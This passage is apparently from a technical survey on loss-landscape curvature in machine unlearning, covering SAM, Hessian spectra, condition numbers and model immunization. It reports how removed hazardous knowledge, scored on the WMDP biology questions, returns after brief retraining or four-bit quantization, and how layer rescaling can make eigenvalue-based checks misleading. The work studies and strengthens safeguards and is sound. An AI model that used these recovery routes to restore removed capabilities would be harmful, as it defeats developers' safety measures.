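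Meterez and colleagues took 1,200-step measurements of a small language model's spectrum. After training with small or medium batches, and with Adam's rescaling included, the spectrum has a group of large eigenvalues, about as many as there are tokens in the vocabulary (8,192). Their eigenvectors lie mostly in the last layer, which turns activations into scores for the next token. Beyond this group, the eigenvalues fall off steadily, with the i-th roughly proportional to i^−0.96 for the Gauss-Newton matrix and i^−0.65 for the Hessian.

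They also measured how the gradient is spread over these directions, which is relevant to whether a lost skill lies along steep or gentle ones. On a quadratic loss, direction i accounts for c_i²/(2λ_i) of the loss above the minimum, where c_i is the gradient's component along it. This share fell slowly with i in the part of the tail they could resolve, as i^−0.3 to i^−0.6 for the rescaled Hessian. At that rate, the many gentle directions together account for more of the remaining loss than the few steep ones. If an unlearned model's forget loss were similar, the top eigenvalue would affect relearning mainly by limiting the learning rate.

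Negative eigenvalues are also common. Granziol and Juarev measured extremely large ones in a 120-billion-weight open model from OpenAI, but they used only ten Lanczos steps and call the measurement indicative.

Bui and colleagues encountered the flat directions when they tried to use the Hessian for unlearning. Newton unlearning removes data by moving the weights by −H⁻¹g, where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on the retained data. This divides the gradient's component in each direction by the curvature there, so a tiny eigenvalue produces a very large step. In an image classifier with 20,728 weights, they found many eigenvalues at or near zero, and the rank of the Hessian fell as training converged. When they tried to remove one class of images, the usual fixes still gave steps averaging about 3,700 and 840 in length, and accuracy on the retained data dropped to around 10%,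 chance level for ten classes. Their method, which penalizes long steps, moved the weights by 0.36 and kept accuracy at 89%.

They report the same concentration at zero, with some negative eigenvalues, for Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on TOFU. They had tuned this model through a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights, so the spectrum presumably covers only the adapter's 2.1 million weights and not the other 6.7 billion. By Meterez and colleagues' rule of thumb, m Lanczos steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest, so 100 steps cannot distinguish zero from anything below a ten-thousandth of the top eigenvalue. The spectrum was also measured before unlearning, so it does not directly describe the forget loss afterwards.

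The condition number is not usable for such spectra. If the top eigenvalue is 100 and the smallest singular value is 10⁻⁶, the condition number is 10⁸, but if the smallest is 10⁻⁹, it is 10¹¹. Rounding error alone can cause this difference, and if the smallest singular value is exactly zero, the ratio is undefined. Ignoring singular values below some cutoff makes the condition number finite, but its value then depends on the cutoff.

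### Same function, different eigenvalue

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) points out that even a perfectly measured top eigenvalue depends on how the weights are scaled between layers. For example, a network with two layers of one weight each turns an input x into w · max(0, ux). For x = 1 and a positive u, the output is uw. Suppose the right answer is 1 and unlearning has lowered the output to 0.25, so the forget loss is ½(uw − 1)². The weights could be u = w = 0.5, or u = 5 and w = 0.05. Multiplying the first layer by ten and dividing the second by ten leaves the output the same for every input, but changes the curvature and gradient of the loss.

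| | u = 0.5, w = 0.5 | u = 5, w = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Output for x = 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Top eigenvalue | 0.75 | 25 |
| Gradient norm | 0.53 | 3.75 |
| Steps to reach 0.9 at learning rate 0.01 | 165 | 7 |
| Steps to reach 0.9 at learning rate 0.1 | 16 | error grows at first |

In general, multiplying a layer by α divides its part of the gradient by α and its block of the Hessian by α². Dinh and colleagues used this to prove that any minimum with a nonzero Hessian in such a network has an equivalent minimum with an arbitrarily large top eigenvalue. In deeper networks many eigenvalues can grow at once, so looking at the whole spectrum does not solve the problem.

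The same trick works on language models. Attention compares queries with keys by multiplying them, so scaling the query weights by c and the key weights by 1/c leaves every prediction unchanged, as *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) points out. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) lists a similar exact rescaling for the feed-forward layers of Llama-style models.

The top eigenvalue alone therefore can't show that knowledge is gone. The two networks in the table answer every question identically, yet their eigenvalues differ by a factor of 33. A developer could raise a model's eigenvalue without removing any knowledge, and Rosati and colleagues' spectral deformation raises it on purpose. Comparing eigenvalues is probably less misleading between models unlearned briefly from the same original, whose layers still have similar scales, than between different model families.

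The objection is weaker when the question is how fast a model trains from its exact weights. Dinh and colleagues were writing about generalization, how well a network does on new data, which depends only on the function the network computes. The number of relearning steps also depends on the weights. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) observes that rescaling changes the gradient along with the Hessian, and *Same Function, Different Trajectory* argues that rescaling affects every standard optimizer. In the table, the network with the higher eigenvalue relearns 24 times faster at the low learning rate but overshoots at the high one, which exceeds its limit of 2/25 = 0.08. The eigenvalue is therefore informative about training if the person retraining the model starts from those weights, but that person can also rescale the layers first. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* proposes an optimizer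 add-on that periodically gives paired matrices equal norms, which in the example would turn u = 5 and w = 0.05 back into 0.5 and 0.5.

### Candidate repairs

Scale-adjusted sharpness measures each change to a weight as a fraction of that weight. One version multiplies every Hessian entry H_ij by the two weights θ_i and θ_j, so the factors from rescaling cancel. Both networks in the table then have a top eigenvalue of 0.19. This answers Dinh and colleagues' objection but makes the measure worse at predicting relearning, because one network relearns in 165 steps and the other in 7.

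*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) instead measures curvature relative to the Fisher matrix. Its proof of invariance covers any smooth reparameterization, but only where the gradient is zero, and the gradient of the forget loss is often nonzero at an unlearned model. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), which proposes a measure based on the normalized spectrum, says that invariance is necessary but does not guarantee a strong correlation with generalization. Full invariance is not desirable in a measure meant to predict relearning speed.

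Curvature is better measured along the optimizer's update direction. Kalra and colleagues define critical sharpness as 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which the next update raises the loss. To find η_c, they take the update direction from training, double or halve the learning rate until they have bracketed η_c, and then narrow the interval. This usually takes five or six forward passes and no second derivatives. Applied to the first relearning updates, the method would use the attacker's data and optimizer. But it only measures how large one update can be before the loss rises, not how many updates the model needs to relearn.

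For Adam, the alternative is the top eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian, which is rescaled by the divisors Adam applies to each parameter's update. Adam computes these divisors from past gradients, and a new relearning run has none. Even with past gradients, the top eigenvalue can be misleading. In a model that Meterez and colleagues trained with large batches, the preconditioned Hessian had extreme eigenvalues of both signs, concentrated in one type of feed-forward matrix. They suspect the cause is nearly inactive neurons, whose divisors have shrunk almost to zero. Such eigenvalues may have little to do with the forgotten skill.

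A low-rank adapter adds a product BA of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. If the attacker trains only the adapter, only curvature within it matters. Storing 1,200 Lanczos vectors would take about 10 gigabytes for the adapter in Bui and colleagues' experiment, compared with 32 terabytes for all the weights of Llama-2-7B, although each Hessian-vector product still has to run through the whole model. The scaling problem remains, however, because multiplying B by c and dividing A by c changes the curvature but leaves BA unchanged. Adapters usually start with B at zero and A random, so the curvature along B grows with the square of A's scale, which the attacker chooses. Curvature measured within the adapter also does not apply to an attacker who trains all the weights, as in the WMDP test.

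The local learning coefficient replaces curvature with volume. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, consider the weights near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the lowest value. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set falls roughly as ε^q, and q is the coefficient. For the loss a² + b² it is 1, and for the much flatter a²b⁴ it is 1/4. They prove that smooth, invertible changes of the weights leave q unchanged. To estimate it, they let the weights wander near the minimum θ* under noisy training steps and compute

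$$\hat q=\frac{n}{\log n}\Big(\text{average loss while wandering}-L(\theta^*)\Big)$$

where n is the number of training examples. Each sample costs about as much as one training step. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, checked the estimates against known values in networks without nonlinearities, with up to 100 million weights, and found them accurate. With suitable preconditioning, the estimates also stayed the same under Dinh and colleagues' rescaling.

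The coefficient has two drawbacks as a predictor of relearning steps. It ignores how steep the directions are, so the narrow valley ½(100a² + b²) and the round bowl ½(a² + b²) both have a coefficient of 1, although gradient descent needs many more steps in the valley. It is also defined at a minimum, while an unlearned model usually sits well above any minimum of the forget loss. Moving away from that point would tend to lower the loss, and the estimate could be negative.

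## Unlearning into flat regions

A developer can get an unlearned model into a flat region without measuring curvature, by changing the unlearning objective so that the forgetting has to survive small changes to the weights. The usual method is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which minimizes the worst loss within a small ball around the current weights. Researchers devised SAM to help models do better on new data, and Fan and colleagues applied it to relearning.

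### Relearning as a worst-case change of the weights

Someone who retrains an unlearned model adds a change δ to its weights θ. Fan and colleagues assume that δ is no longer than a small radius ρ, and that the person retraining the model wants to raise the unlearning term ℓ_u, which the developer minimizes. Unlearning against the worst such change means solving

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\;\ell_u(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

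where ℓ_r is the retain loss, still evaluated at the unperturbed weights.

For a small ρ, the unlearning term changes by about δᵀ∇ℓ_u(θ). This product is largest when δ points along the gradient and uses the full radius:

$$\delta^*=\rho\,\frac{\nabla\ell_u(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla\ell_u(\theta)\rVert}$$

Each training step computes the gradient of the unlearning term, moves the weights a distance ρ along it, and computes the gradient again. It then restores the original weights and updates them using the second gradient together with the retain gradient. This requires one extra gradient computation on the forget examples per step.

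The NPO gradient for an answer is a positive multiple of ∇ log π_θ, so for a single answer δ* points in the direction that plain gradient descent on that answer would move the weights. SAM therefore simulates the start of relearning and trains the model to forget from there. For a batch of answers, δ* matches the relearning direction less closely, because NPO gives more weight to the answers the model has forgotten least.

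Putting δ* back into the objective shows what SAM penalizes:

$$\ell_u(\theta+\delta^*)\;\approx\;\ell_u(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla\ell_u(\theta)\rVert$$

To first order, SAM penalizes the gradient norm ‖∇ℓ_u‖. Curvature affects training through the gradient of this norm, which is Hv, where H is the Hessian of ℓ_u and v is ∇ℓ_u scaled to length one. Fan and colleagues infer that ‖Hv‖ goes to zero as training converges, and that SAM therefore reduces curvature.

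This inference is too strong. Training settles where the whole gradient vanishes, so that

$$\rho Hv=-(\nabla\ell_u+\lambda\nabla\ell_r)$$

and Hv is zero only if the unlearning and retain gradients already cancel without the penalty. Even then the unlearning term is flat only along v, one direction among billions. The curvature along v is the directional sharpness of Kalra and colleagues, applied to the unlearning term, and it can be zero while the top eigenvalue is large.

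Fan and colleagues try four other ways of smoothing. Randomized smoothing averages the unlearning term over three samples of Gaussian noise in the weights. The gradient term averages out, leaving a penalty of ½σ² times the trace of H, where σ² is the noise variance. Gradient penalty adds the gradient norm to the objective. Curvature regularization adds the difference between the gradients at θ + μv and at θ, which for small μ is about μ‖Hv‖. Weight averaging takes the mean of weight snapshots saved every five steps from step 100 of a 125-step unlearning run, with no added penalty.

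### Accuracy after a little retraining

The main experiments use Zephyr-7B, with biosecurity text as the forget set, Wikipedia text as the retain set and a SAM radius of 0.01. Fan and colleagues retrain each unlearned model on 20, 40 or 60 forget examples for one pass, or on 20 examples for two or three passes, and average over five random draws. They report "unlearning effectiveness", which is 100% minus the accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. The table gives accuracy instead, so a lower number after retraining means more resistance to retraining. Random guessing scores 25%, and the original model scores about 64%.

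| Method | Before | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, 2 passes | 20 examples, 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 60% | 63% |
| With SAM | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 37% | 41% |
| With randomized smoothing | 26% | 35% | 50% | 59% | 54% | 58% |
| With curvature regularization | 25% | 38% | 56% | 57% | 41% | 48% |
| With gradient penalty | 27% | 39% | 56% | 57% | 42% | 57% |
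| With weight averaging | 26% | 31% | 55% | 60% | 39% | 57% |

Every smoothed model resists retraining better than plain NPO in every column, and SAM is best or tied for best throughout. Plain NPO scores 44% on MMLU and NPO with SAM scores 42%, so general damage to the model does not explain the difference. But the SAM model still regains about three quarters of its lost accuracy after one pass over 60 examples.

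Three passes over 20 examples take as many updates as one pass over 60 if the batch size is the same. Plain NPO reaches 63% either way. The SAM model reaches 41% with 20 examples and 55% with 60, so its resistance to relearning depends on how varied the relearning data are. A step count measured on one relearning set may therefore not apply to another.

SAM also helps other unlearning methods, but by very different amounts. After three passes of relearning on 20 examples, it lowers the recovered accuracy from 64% to 47% for gradient ascent combined with a retain loss, but only from 64% to 59% for RMU. Fan and colleagues point out that RMU changes only layers 5 to 7, while relearning can change all 32. The RMU model resisted relearning better when they let SAM perturb layers 1 to 7 than when SAM perturbed only the layers that RMU changes.

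On MUSE, a benchmark for removing copyrighted text, the gains are smaller. Its verbatim score measures how closely a model reproduces the forgotten passages word for word. For a Llama-2 model with seven billion weights and BBC news articles as the forget set, this score was 58.3 before unlearning and 0 afterwards. Relearning raised it to 56.6 with plain NPO and 51.5 with SAM. For a similar model and the Harry Potter books, the score was 99.6 before unlearning, and relearning brought it back to 67.5 with NPO and 58.4 with SAM. (The paper gives the number of relearning examples as 75 to 125 in the text but 200 to 600 in a figure caption.) The gain also depends on the radius ρ. At ρ = 0.001, the verbatim score on the books recovered to 70.9, slightly higher than without SAM, and at ρ = 0.1 the model did not forget properly.

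All these results are scores after a fixed amount of retraining. Fan and colleagues did not count the steps needed to reach a threshold. An independent test, discussed later, counted them for NPO with and without SAM. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) explicitly predicts that training needs more steps to leave a flatter region, but it addresses a different problem, in which images are altered so that classifiers cannot learn from them.

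### What the loss plots can show

Fan and colleagues support the claim of flatness with plots and report no eigenvalues. They choose two random directions in weight space, move the unlearned model along both, and plot the prediction loss on the forget set as a surface. The surface is sharp around the NPO model and much smoother around all five smoothed models. The surfaces hardly differ on the retain set.

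Plots of the loss along random directions are weak evidence about the top eigenvalue of the Hessian. The curvature along a random direction is, on average, the trace of the Hessian divided by the number of weights. In a model with seven billion weights, an eigenvalue of 100 adds only about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ to that average, so the plot would not show it. The plots show how the loss responds to random changes in the weights, but relearning makes directed changes.

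The plots also show a different loss from the one that SAM smooths. In gradient ascent the two losses have opposite signs, so a sharp minimum of the unlearning term is a sharp peak of the forget loss, with a large negative eigenvalue. Relearning leaves such a peak quickly. In the earlier example, the distance from the ridge grew tenfold in 25 steps with an eigenvalue of −100, but the same growth would take about 2,300 steps if smoothing brought the eigenvalue to −1.

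On this reading, the flatness argument concerns the most negative eigenvalue of the forget loss, while Rosati and colleagues' argument that high curvature forces smaller steps mainly concerns large positive eigenvalues. Both arguments can be true, in which case the top eigenvalue of the forget loss would be the wrong number for testing the flatness argument. The relation between the two losses is less direct with NPO, but the same caution applies.

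Other researchers have adopted the explanation without measuring eigenvalues. In *Beyond Sharp Minima*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to lower Zephyr's score on the WMDP biology questions from 64.45% to 27.10%. Two training passes over sets of about 40 forget examples raised it to between 38% and 51%. They attribute this recovery to a sharp minimum, and their evidence is again a plot along two directions. Their remedy, StableUN, takes a trial unlearning step and checks the forgetting at several nearby points. Some of these points lie in worst-case directions, some come from random noise, and one is an average with earlier weights. StableUN also uses a second signal to protect retained skills, and removes the part of one signal's gradient that conflicts with the other's. They report that StableUN resists relearning better than the unlearning methods it builds on.

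Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, extended SAM to models that describe images. The unwanted behavior is hallucination, or mentioning objects that are not in the picture. They compared their method, SARE, with an earlier unlearning method, EFUF, by retraining the unlearned models on up to 140 of the examples that had caused hallucinations. The table shows a standard hallucination score for captions, where lower is better.

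| Model | Before unlearning | EFUF | EFUF after 140 examples | SARE | SARE after 140 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 49.4 | 41.8 | 48.9 | 34.4 | 34.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl-7B | 69.6 | 43.6 | 59.1 | 37.3 | 45.8 |

The SAM-trained LLaVA model hardly changes, while mPLUG-Owl relearns about half as much as it does after EFUF. Both results suggest that Fan and colleagues' finding extends beyond text, but they are not evidence about curvature. Fang and colleagues judged that computing exact sharpness would take too much compute for models of this size, so they used the damage done by relearning as a stand-in. A model that resists relearning is therefore flat by definition, and this measure of sharpness cannot predict relearning.

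### Small moves and long ones

Low curvature does give one guarantee. If the forget loss has gradient norm g at the unlearned model, and no curvature along the way exceeds σ in absolute value, then a move of length d lowers the loss by at most

$$g\,d+\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma d^2$$

Relearning must therefore move the weights at least a certain distance to lower the loss by a given amount. The minimum distances for a drop of 2 are as follows.

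| | Curvature at most 100 | Curvature at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm 0.1 | 0.20 | 1.90 |
| Gradient norm 10 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Low curvature protects an unlearned model from retraining only if the gradient is also small. When the gradient is small, cutting the curvature a hundredfold makes the distance the weights must move almost ten times longer. When the gradient is large, the same cut adds only about 60%, because the slope alone is enough to bring the loss down.

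A longer distance also does not always mean more steps, because retraining can use a larger learning rate in flat regions. Fan and colleagues fixed the amount of retraining, so they did not test tuning the learning rate separately for each model.

The radius is also a problem, because SAM with ρ = 0.01 controls the unlearning term only within a distance of 0.01 from the current weights. Adam's first update moves each weight by about the learning rate. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a model with seven billion weights moves about 10⁻⁵ × √(7 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.84 in total, or 84 times the radius. Only part of this movement lies along the worst direction, but a single relearning step probably still takes the model beyond that radius. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes how similar damage can occur during unlearning itself, when an update that looks small overall is large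 compared with the width of a flat basin and pushes the weights into sharply curved regions beyond it.

SAM's benefit in the experiments must therefore come from an effect that extends well beyond the ball. The smoothness may extend further than the objective requires, or SAM may lead the unlearning run to a different region of weight space. Fan and colleagues' tests with adversarial prompts suggest the second possibility. The prompts recovered much of the forgotten knowledge from the plain NPO model but none from the models with SAM or randomized smoothing, even though a prompt changes no weights. Compared with the original model, the plain NPO model's predictions had barely changed for the first few words of an answer, while the smoothed models' predictions had changed there too. More thorough forgetting could explain both the resistance to prompts and part of the resistance to relearning.

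Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, state precisely what SAM can promise. Their method minimizes the retain loss on the condition that the forget loss stays above a threshold α. It applies this condition to the lowest forget loss within a small ball:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho_f} L_f(\theta+\delta)\;\ge\;\alpha$$

Here L_f is the ordinary prediction loss, so the condition constrains the same loss that relearning reduces. A multiplier grows while the model violates the condition and shrinks while the model meets it. The forgetting updates stop once the multiplier reaches zero, which avoids forgetting more than necessary. If the condition held exactly, no weight change smaller than ρ_f could bring the forget loss below α, but in practice a single gradient step only approximates the inner minimum. Choi and colleagues add that robustness to such changes does not by itself imply resistance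 to attempts to recover the knowledge.

### Rounding the weights

Flatness should help most against weight changes that aren't aimed at the forgotten knowledge. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, looks like such a change. To first order, a move of length d straight down the gradient changes the loss by gd, where g is the gradient's magnitude. A random move of the same length changes it by roughly gd/√n, where n is the number of weights. With seven billion weights, the random move's effect is about 84,000 times smaller. The gradient therefore matters much less for an undirected move, and the average curvature matters much more.

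*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure of unlearning under quantization to sharp curvature of the forget loss, and supports this with plots along random directions. On the news part of MUSE, unlearned models kept on average about 13% of the original model's knowledge of the forgotten articles, and rounding the weights to four bits raised this to about 54%. However, the paper's results suggest a simpler cause. The unlearned models were trained with gradient ascent or NPO, each with a penalty that keeps predictions on retained text close to the original ones.

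| Model | Verbatim score, forget set | Knowledge score, forget set | Knowledge score, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, full precision | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Original, 4 bits | 34.2 | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Gradient ascent, full precision | 14.1 | 27.1 | 23.1 |
| Gradient ascent, 4 bits | 33.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| NPO, full precision | 16.6 | 36.6 | 33.3 |
| NPO, 4 bits | 34.1 | 53.7 | 48.8 |

After rounding, both unlearned models score almost the same as the rounded original on all three measures. They also recover knowledge that unlearning was meant to preserve but had damaged, which a random push out of a sharp basin would be unlikely to achieve. Rounding seems to undo the unlearning. In the scheme that Wang and colleagues describe, the spacing between allowed values is a seventh of the largest weight in a block. If that weight is 0.05, the spacing is about 0.007, and a weight that unlearning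 has moved by 0.001 has only about a one in seven chance of rounding to a different value than before. Most weights would therefore round to the same values as in the original model, whatever the curvature.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to round the most sensitive rows of weights during unlearning, so that the model learns to forget with rounded weights. Combined with updating only the layers that matter most for forgetting, this lowers the rounded gradient-ascent model's knowledge score from 50.9 to 33.0 on the forget set and from 45.8 to 38.9 on the retain set. Because training already includes the rounding, the improvement does not depend on the model being flatter.

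The choice of optimizer also affects how well unlearning survives quantization. Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, ran NPO on MUSE with several optimizers and then rounded the weights to four bits. The models had forgotten about equally well before rounding. Afterwards, the model trained with Sophia, an optimizer that uses estimates of the Hessian, retained the least forgetting, and the one trained with ordinary Adam retained somewhat more. A version of Adam that uses only the sign of each update did much better than either. Lang and colleagues suggest that cruder optimizers end in basins that are harder to disturb. They also recommend optimizers that estimate the gradient from loss values at randomly perturbed weights, a form of randomized smoothing. But step size could also explain the advantage of sign-only updates. At a given learning rate, they move every weight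 by the full amount at each step, so fewer weights would round back to their old values. Lang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a higher learning rate during unlearning made the forgetting more robust to quantization, which also fits this explanation.

### Low curvature or a small gradient

SAM penalizes the gradient norm, so its benefit could come from a small gradient rather than low curvature. Fan and colleagues' variants offer a rough comparison. The gradient penalty targets the gradient and curvature regularization targets ‖Hv‖, yet after relearning the two models score within one percentage point of each other in four of the five tests. Curvature regularization does better in the remaining test, which uses three passes over 20 examples, at 48% against 57%. SAM beats the gradient penalty in all five tests although the two objectives agree to first order, but Fan and colleagues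 searched very different strengths for them, from 0.001 to 0.1 for SAM and from 1 to 10 for the penalty. These comparisons cannot settle the question without gradient norms and eigenvalues for the same models.

With NPO, training can also shrink the penalty without flattening the forget loss, because the NPO gradient shrinks as the forgotten answers become less likely. When r^β in the NPO loss falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the penalty becomes nine times smaller even if the forget loss is as steep as before. SAM may therefore work partly by making the forgotten answers less likely. This would not show up in WMDP accuracy, because all the models already score near chance before relearning.

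The sharpness measures in this literature also mix gradient size with curvature. Wu and colleagues define sharpness as the largest rise in the unlearning loss within a given radius. At a radius of 0.01, a gradient norm of 10 contributes about 0.1 to that rise, and a curvature of 100 along the gradient contributes 0.005. Wu and colleagues also argue that unlearning moves into sharp minima because steepest descent favors large gradients, but gradient size is different from curvature, and the gradient is zero at a minimum.

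Wang and colleagues estimate curvature by averaging the squared gradient of each weight, which is called the empirical Fisher information. It approximates curvature only for a model that predicts its text well. For the confidently wrong model in the earlier example with two possible next words, the squared gradient overstates the curvature a thousandfold. A fall in this measure after smoothing could therefore reflect a smaller gradient rather than lower curvature. If the forget loss stays high while its gradient shrinks, the model is on a plateau, which other methods aim for directly.

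### Sharp on purpose

SAM does not necessarily make forgetting more thorough. Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, studied it in image classifiers, using gradient ascent on the forget set and gradient descent on the retain set. In ordinary training, SAM keeps a network from memorizing the noise in individual images. Tang and Khanna prove that, in a small two-layer network, SAM still does this on the retain set during unlearning, but fits the noise in the forget set about as much as ordinary gradient descent does. In their experiments with the larger ResNet-50, SAM often left accuracy on the forget set higher than unlearning without SAM did, but it performed better overall because it preserved the remaining skills better.

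This led them to Sharp MinMax, which divides the weights into two groups. One group learns the retain set with SAM, and the other unlearns the forget set while maximizing sharpness. They score the result by how closely its accuracies match those of a model retrained without the forget set, where 100% is an exact match. On ImageNet, gradient ascent scored 83.8% on average, gradient ascent with SAM scored 84.6%, and Sharp MinMax scored 87.7%.

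Tang and Khanna report that adding SAM to existing methods makes them more resistant to relearning, in agreement with Fan and colleagues. But they also report that Sharp MinMax stays resistant, because relearning mostly affects the sharp group of weights. If that holds in language models, resistance depends on which weights are sharp and whether the retained skills rely on them, and does not require a flat forget loss.

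## Raising curvature to slow relearning

Rosati and colleagues favor high curvature partly because the alternatives are difficult. The guaranteed number of training steps depends on the smoothness constant L and on how far the weights have to move. Increasing that distance is difficult because the weights of a large pre-trained model are already close to good weights for most new tasks, and gradient-ascent methods designed to increase it have not worked. A developer could also look for a point of high loss that gradient descent cannot leave, but such points are rare in deep networks and hard to find. Others had already tried to slow training through curvature, but by raising the condition number.

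### A badly conditioned harmful task

Zheng and colleagues study model immunization, which means preparing a model before release so that it is hard to fine-tune for a harmful task but still easy to use for others. In their setting, the person misusing the model freezes everything except a new final layer w, a procedure called linear probing. The frozen part turns an input x into the features xᵀθ, where θ is a square matrix, and least squares fits w to the harmful data. Up to a constant factor, the Hessian with respect to w is

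$$H_H(\theta)=\theta^{\top}K_H\,\theta,\qquad K_H=X_H^{\top}X_H$$

where each row of X_H is one harmful input. The pre-training task has its own Hessian H_P, with K_P in place of K_H. Neither w nor the labels appear in these formulas, so the curvature stays constant throughout training and the results for quadratic losses apply exactly.

The model counts as immunized if θ makes the condition number of H_H much larger than it would be with the raw inputs, does not raise that of H_P, and leaves the model good at its pre-training task. Any invertible θ meets the last requirement, because it discards no information and the final layer can compensate for it. For the same reason, an immunized linear model can eventually become as accurate on the harmful task as one that isn't immunized, but it learns more slowly.

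Whether a suitable θ exists depends on how the two datasets are spread. Suppose the inputs have two features, with K_P = diag(100, 1) and K_H = diag(2, 1). Shrinking the first feature tenfold gives H_P = diag(1, 1) and H_H = diag(0.02, 1). The condition number falls from 100 to 1 for the pre-training task and rises from 2 to 50 for the harmful one. If K_H were a multiple of K_P, the two condition numbers would be equal for every θ, so immunization would be impossible. Zheng and colleagues describe this in terms of angles, and write that no θ can lower the first condition number and raise the second when the singular vectors of the two matrices line up in order. That claim is too strong, because the singular vectors in the example line up in order and a suitable θ still exists.

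To find θ, they add two penalties to the pre-training loss. For a p × p Hessian with k nonzero singular values σ_i, these are

$$R_{\mathrm{ill}}=\frac{1}{\frac{1}{2k}\sum_i\sigma_i^2-\frac12\sigma_{\min}^2},\qquad R_{\mathrm{well}}=\tfrac12\sigma_{\max}^2-\tfrac{1}{2p}\sum_i\sigma_i^2$$

The denominator of R_ill is half the gap between the average squared singular value and the smallest one. Minimizing R_ill on the harmful task widens this gap, which raises the condition number. R_well is half the gap between the largest squared singular value and the average, and minimizing it on the pre-training task brings the largest value closer to the rest. Zheng and colleagues prove that small enough gradient steps, rescaled by the inverse of the data matrix, raise the condition number when taken on R_ill and lower it when taken on R_well. The proof requires the smallest singular value to be unique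 for R_ill and the largest to be unique for R_well. It does not cover training on both penalties together with the pre-training loss.

They first tested this on housing data. The pre-training task was to predict a house's lot area from 79 features, and predicting its sale price stood in for the harmful task. The table shows the factor by which each method changes the two condition numbers. The last column, which they call the relative immunization ratio, is the first factor divided by the second, averaged over five runs. IMMA is an earlier immunization method.

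| Method | Harmful task | Pre-training task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| R_ill alone | 90.0 | 72.4 | 1.2 |
| IMMA | 7.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Optimizing the condition numbers directly | 1.5 | 0.016 | 92.6 |
| Both penalties | 18.9 | 0.053 | 356.2 |

R_ill alone makes the harmful task much harder to train, but it also makes the pre-training task harder by almost as much. With both penalties, the ratio is 356. This overstates how much harder the harmful task becomes, because its condition number rises only nineteenfold and the rest of the ratio comes from a nineteenfold improvement on the pre-training task.

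Gradient descent on the immunized model converged more slowly on the harmful task and faster on the other task. Zheng and colleagues used the step size that lowered the loss most at each iteration, because a naive choice would hide the effect of the condition number. On handwritten digits, where each task was to recognize one digit, the method succeeded for all 90 pairs of tasks, with an average ratio of 70.

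They also immunized two image networks trained on ImageNet. When the harmful task was recognizing car models, the condition number rose 2.4-fold in ResNet18 and 7.9-fold in a vision transformer. When the task was recognizing the country where a photo was taken, it rose 3.3-fold and 20.9-fold. ResNet18's ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.2% to 62.4% with the car task and to 65.0% with the country task, while the transformer's rose slightly with both. Linear probing on the car images was slower after immunization than after any other method they tried.

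These condition numbers are rough because Zheng and colleagues, to save memory, computed them from 100 images at a time and averaged over 20 groups. Each estimate covers at most 100 of ResNet18's 512 feature directions, and its smallest singular value depends on which images are in the group. The theory is also limited to linear probing, whereas relearning in a language model usually changes all the weights. According to *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, a high condition number is necessary but not sufficient for slow training (see the next section).

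### Relearning convergence delay

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, apply the condition number to unlearning itself. They measure the difficulty of relearning by adding up the excess error over the whole relearning run:

$$\mathrm{RCD}=\int_0^{\infty}\big[\Phi(\theta_t)-\Phi(\theta_*)\big]\,dt$$

Here θ_t is the model after t relearning steps, θ* is the model that fits the forget set best, and Φ is either the loss or the error rate on that set. In practice, the sum covers a fixed number of steps. Unlike a step count, the delay doesn't require a threshold score. But a model that starts with a higher error has a longer delay even if it recovers at the same rate, so the delay reflects both how much the model forgot and how fast it relearns.

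For a convex forget loss and gradient descent with learning rate 1/λ₁, they prove that

$$\mathrm{RCD}\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_d}\,\big(L_f(\theta_0)-L_f(\theta_*)\big)$$

where λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the Hessian at the unlearned model θ₀. Each step cuts the remaining loss gap by at least the fraction λ_d/λ₁. If that fraction never gets smaller, the gap shrinks at least exponentially, and adding it up over time gives the bound.

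In the earlier example with curvatures 1,000 and 1, suppose the weights start one unit from the minimum. If the lost skill lies along the gentle direction, the delay is about 250 and the bound is 500. If it lies along the steep direction, a single step reaches the minimum, so the delay is 500 while the bound is 500,000. A high condition number therefore makes a long delay possible but does not guarantee one.

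The proof also assumes that the condition number never rises during relearning. Tran and Woo support this with earlier work on how training changes the Hessian. The assumption seems to conflict with the progressive sharpening that Cohen and colleagues observed, but it could still hold if the smallest eigenvalue rose by at least the same factor as the largest.

Their unlearning method combines training on the retain set with optional gradient ascent on the forget set. At every step it also mixes a little random noise into the weights:

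$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\alpha\,\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{random}}$$

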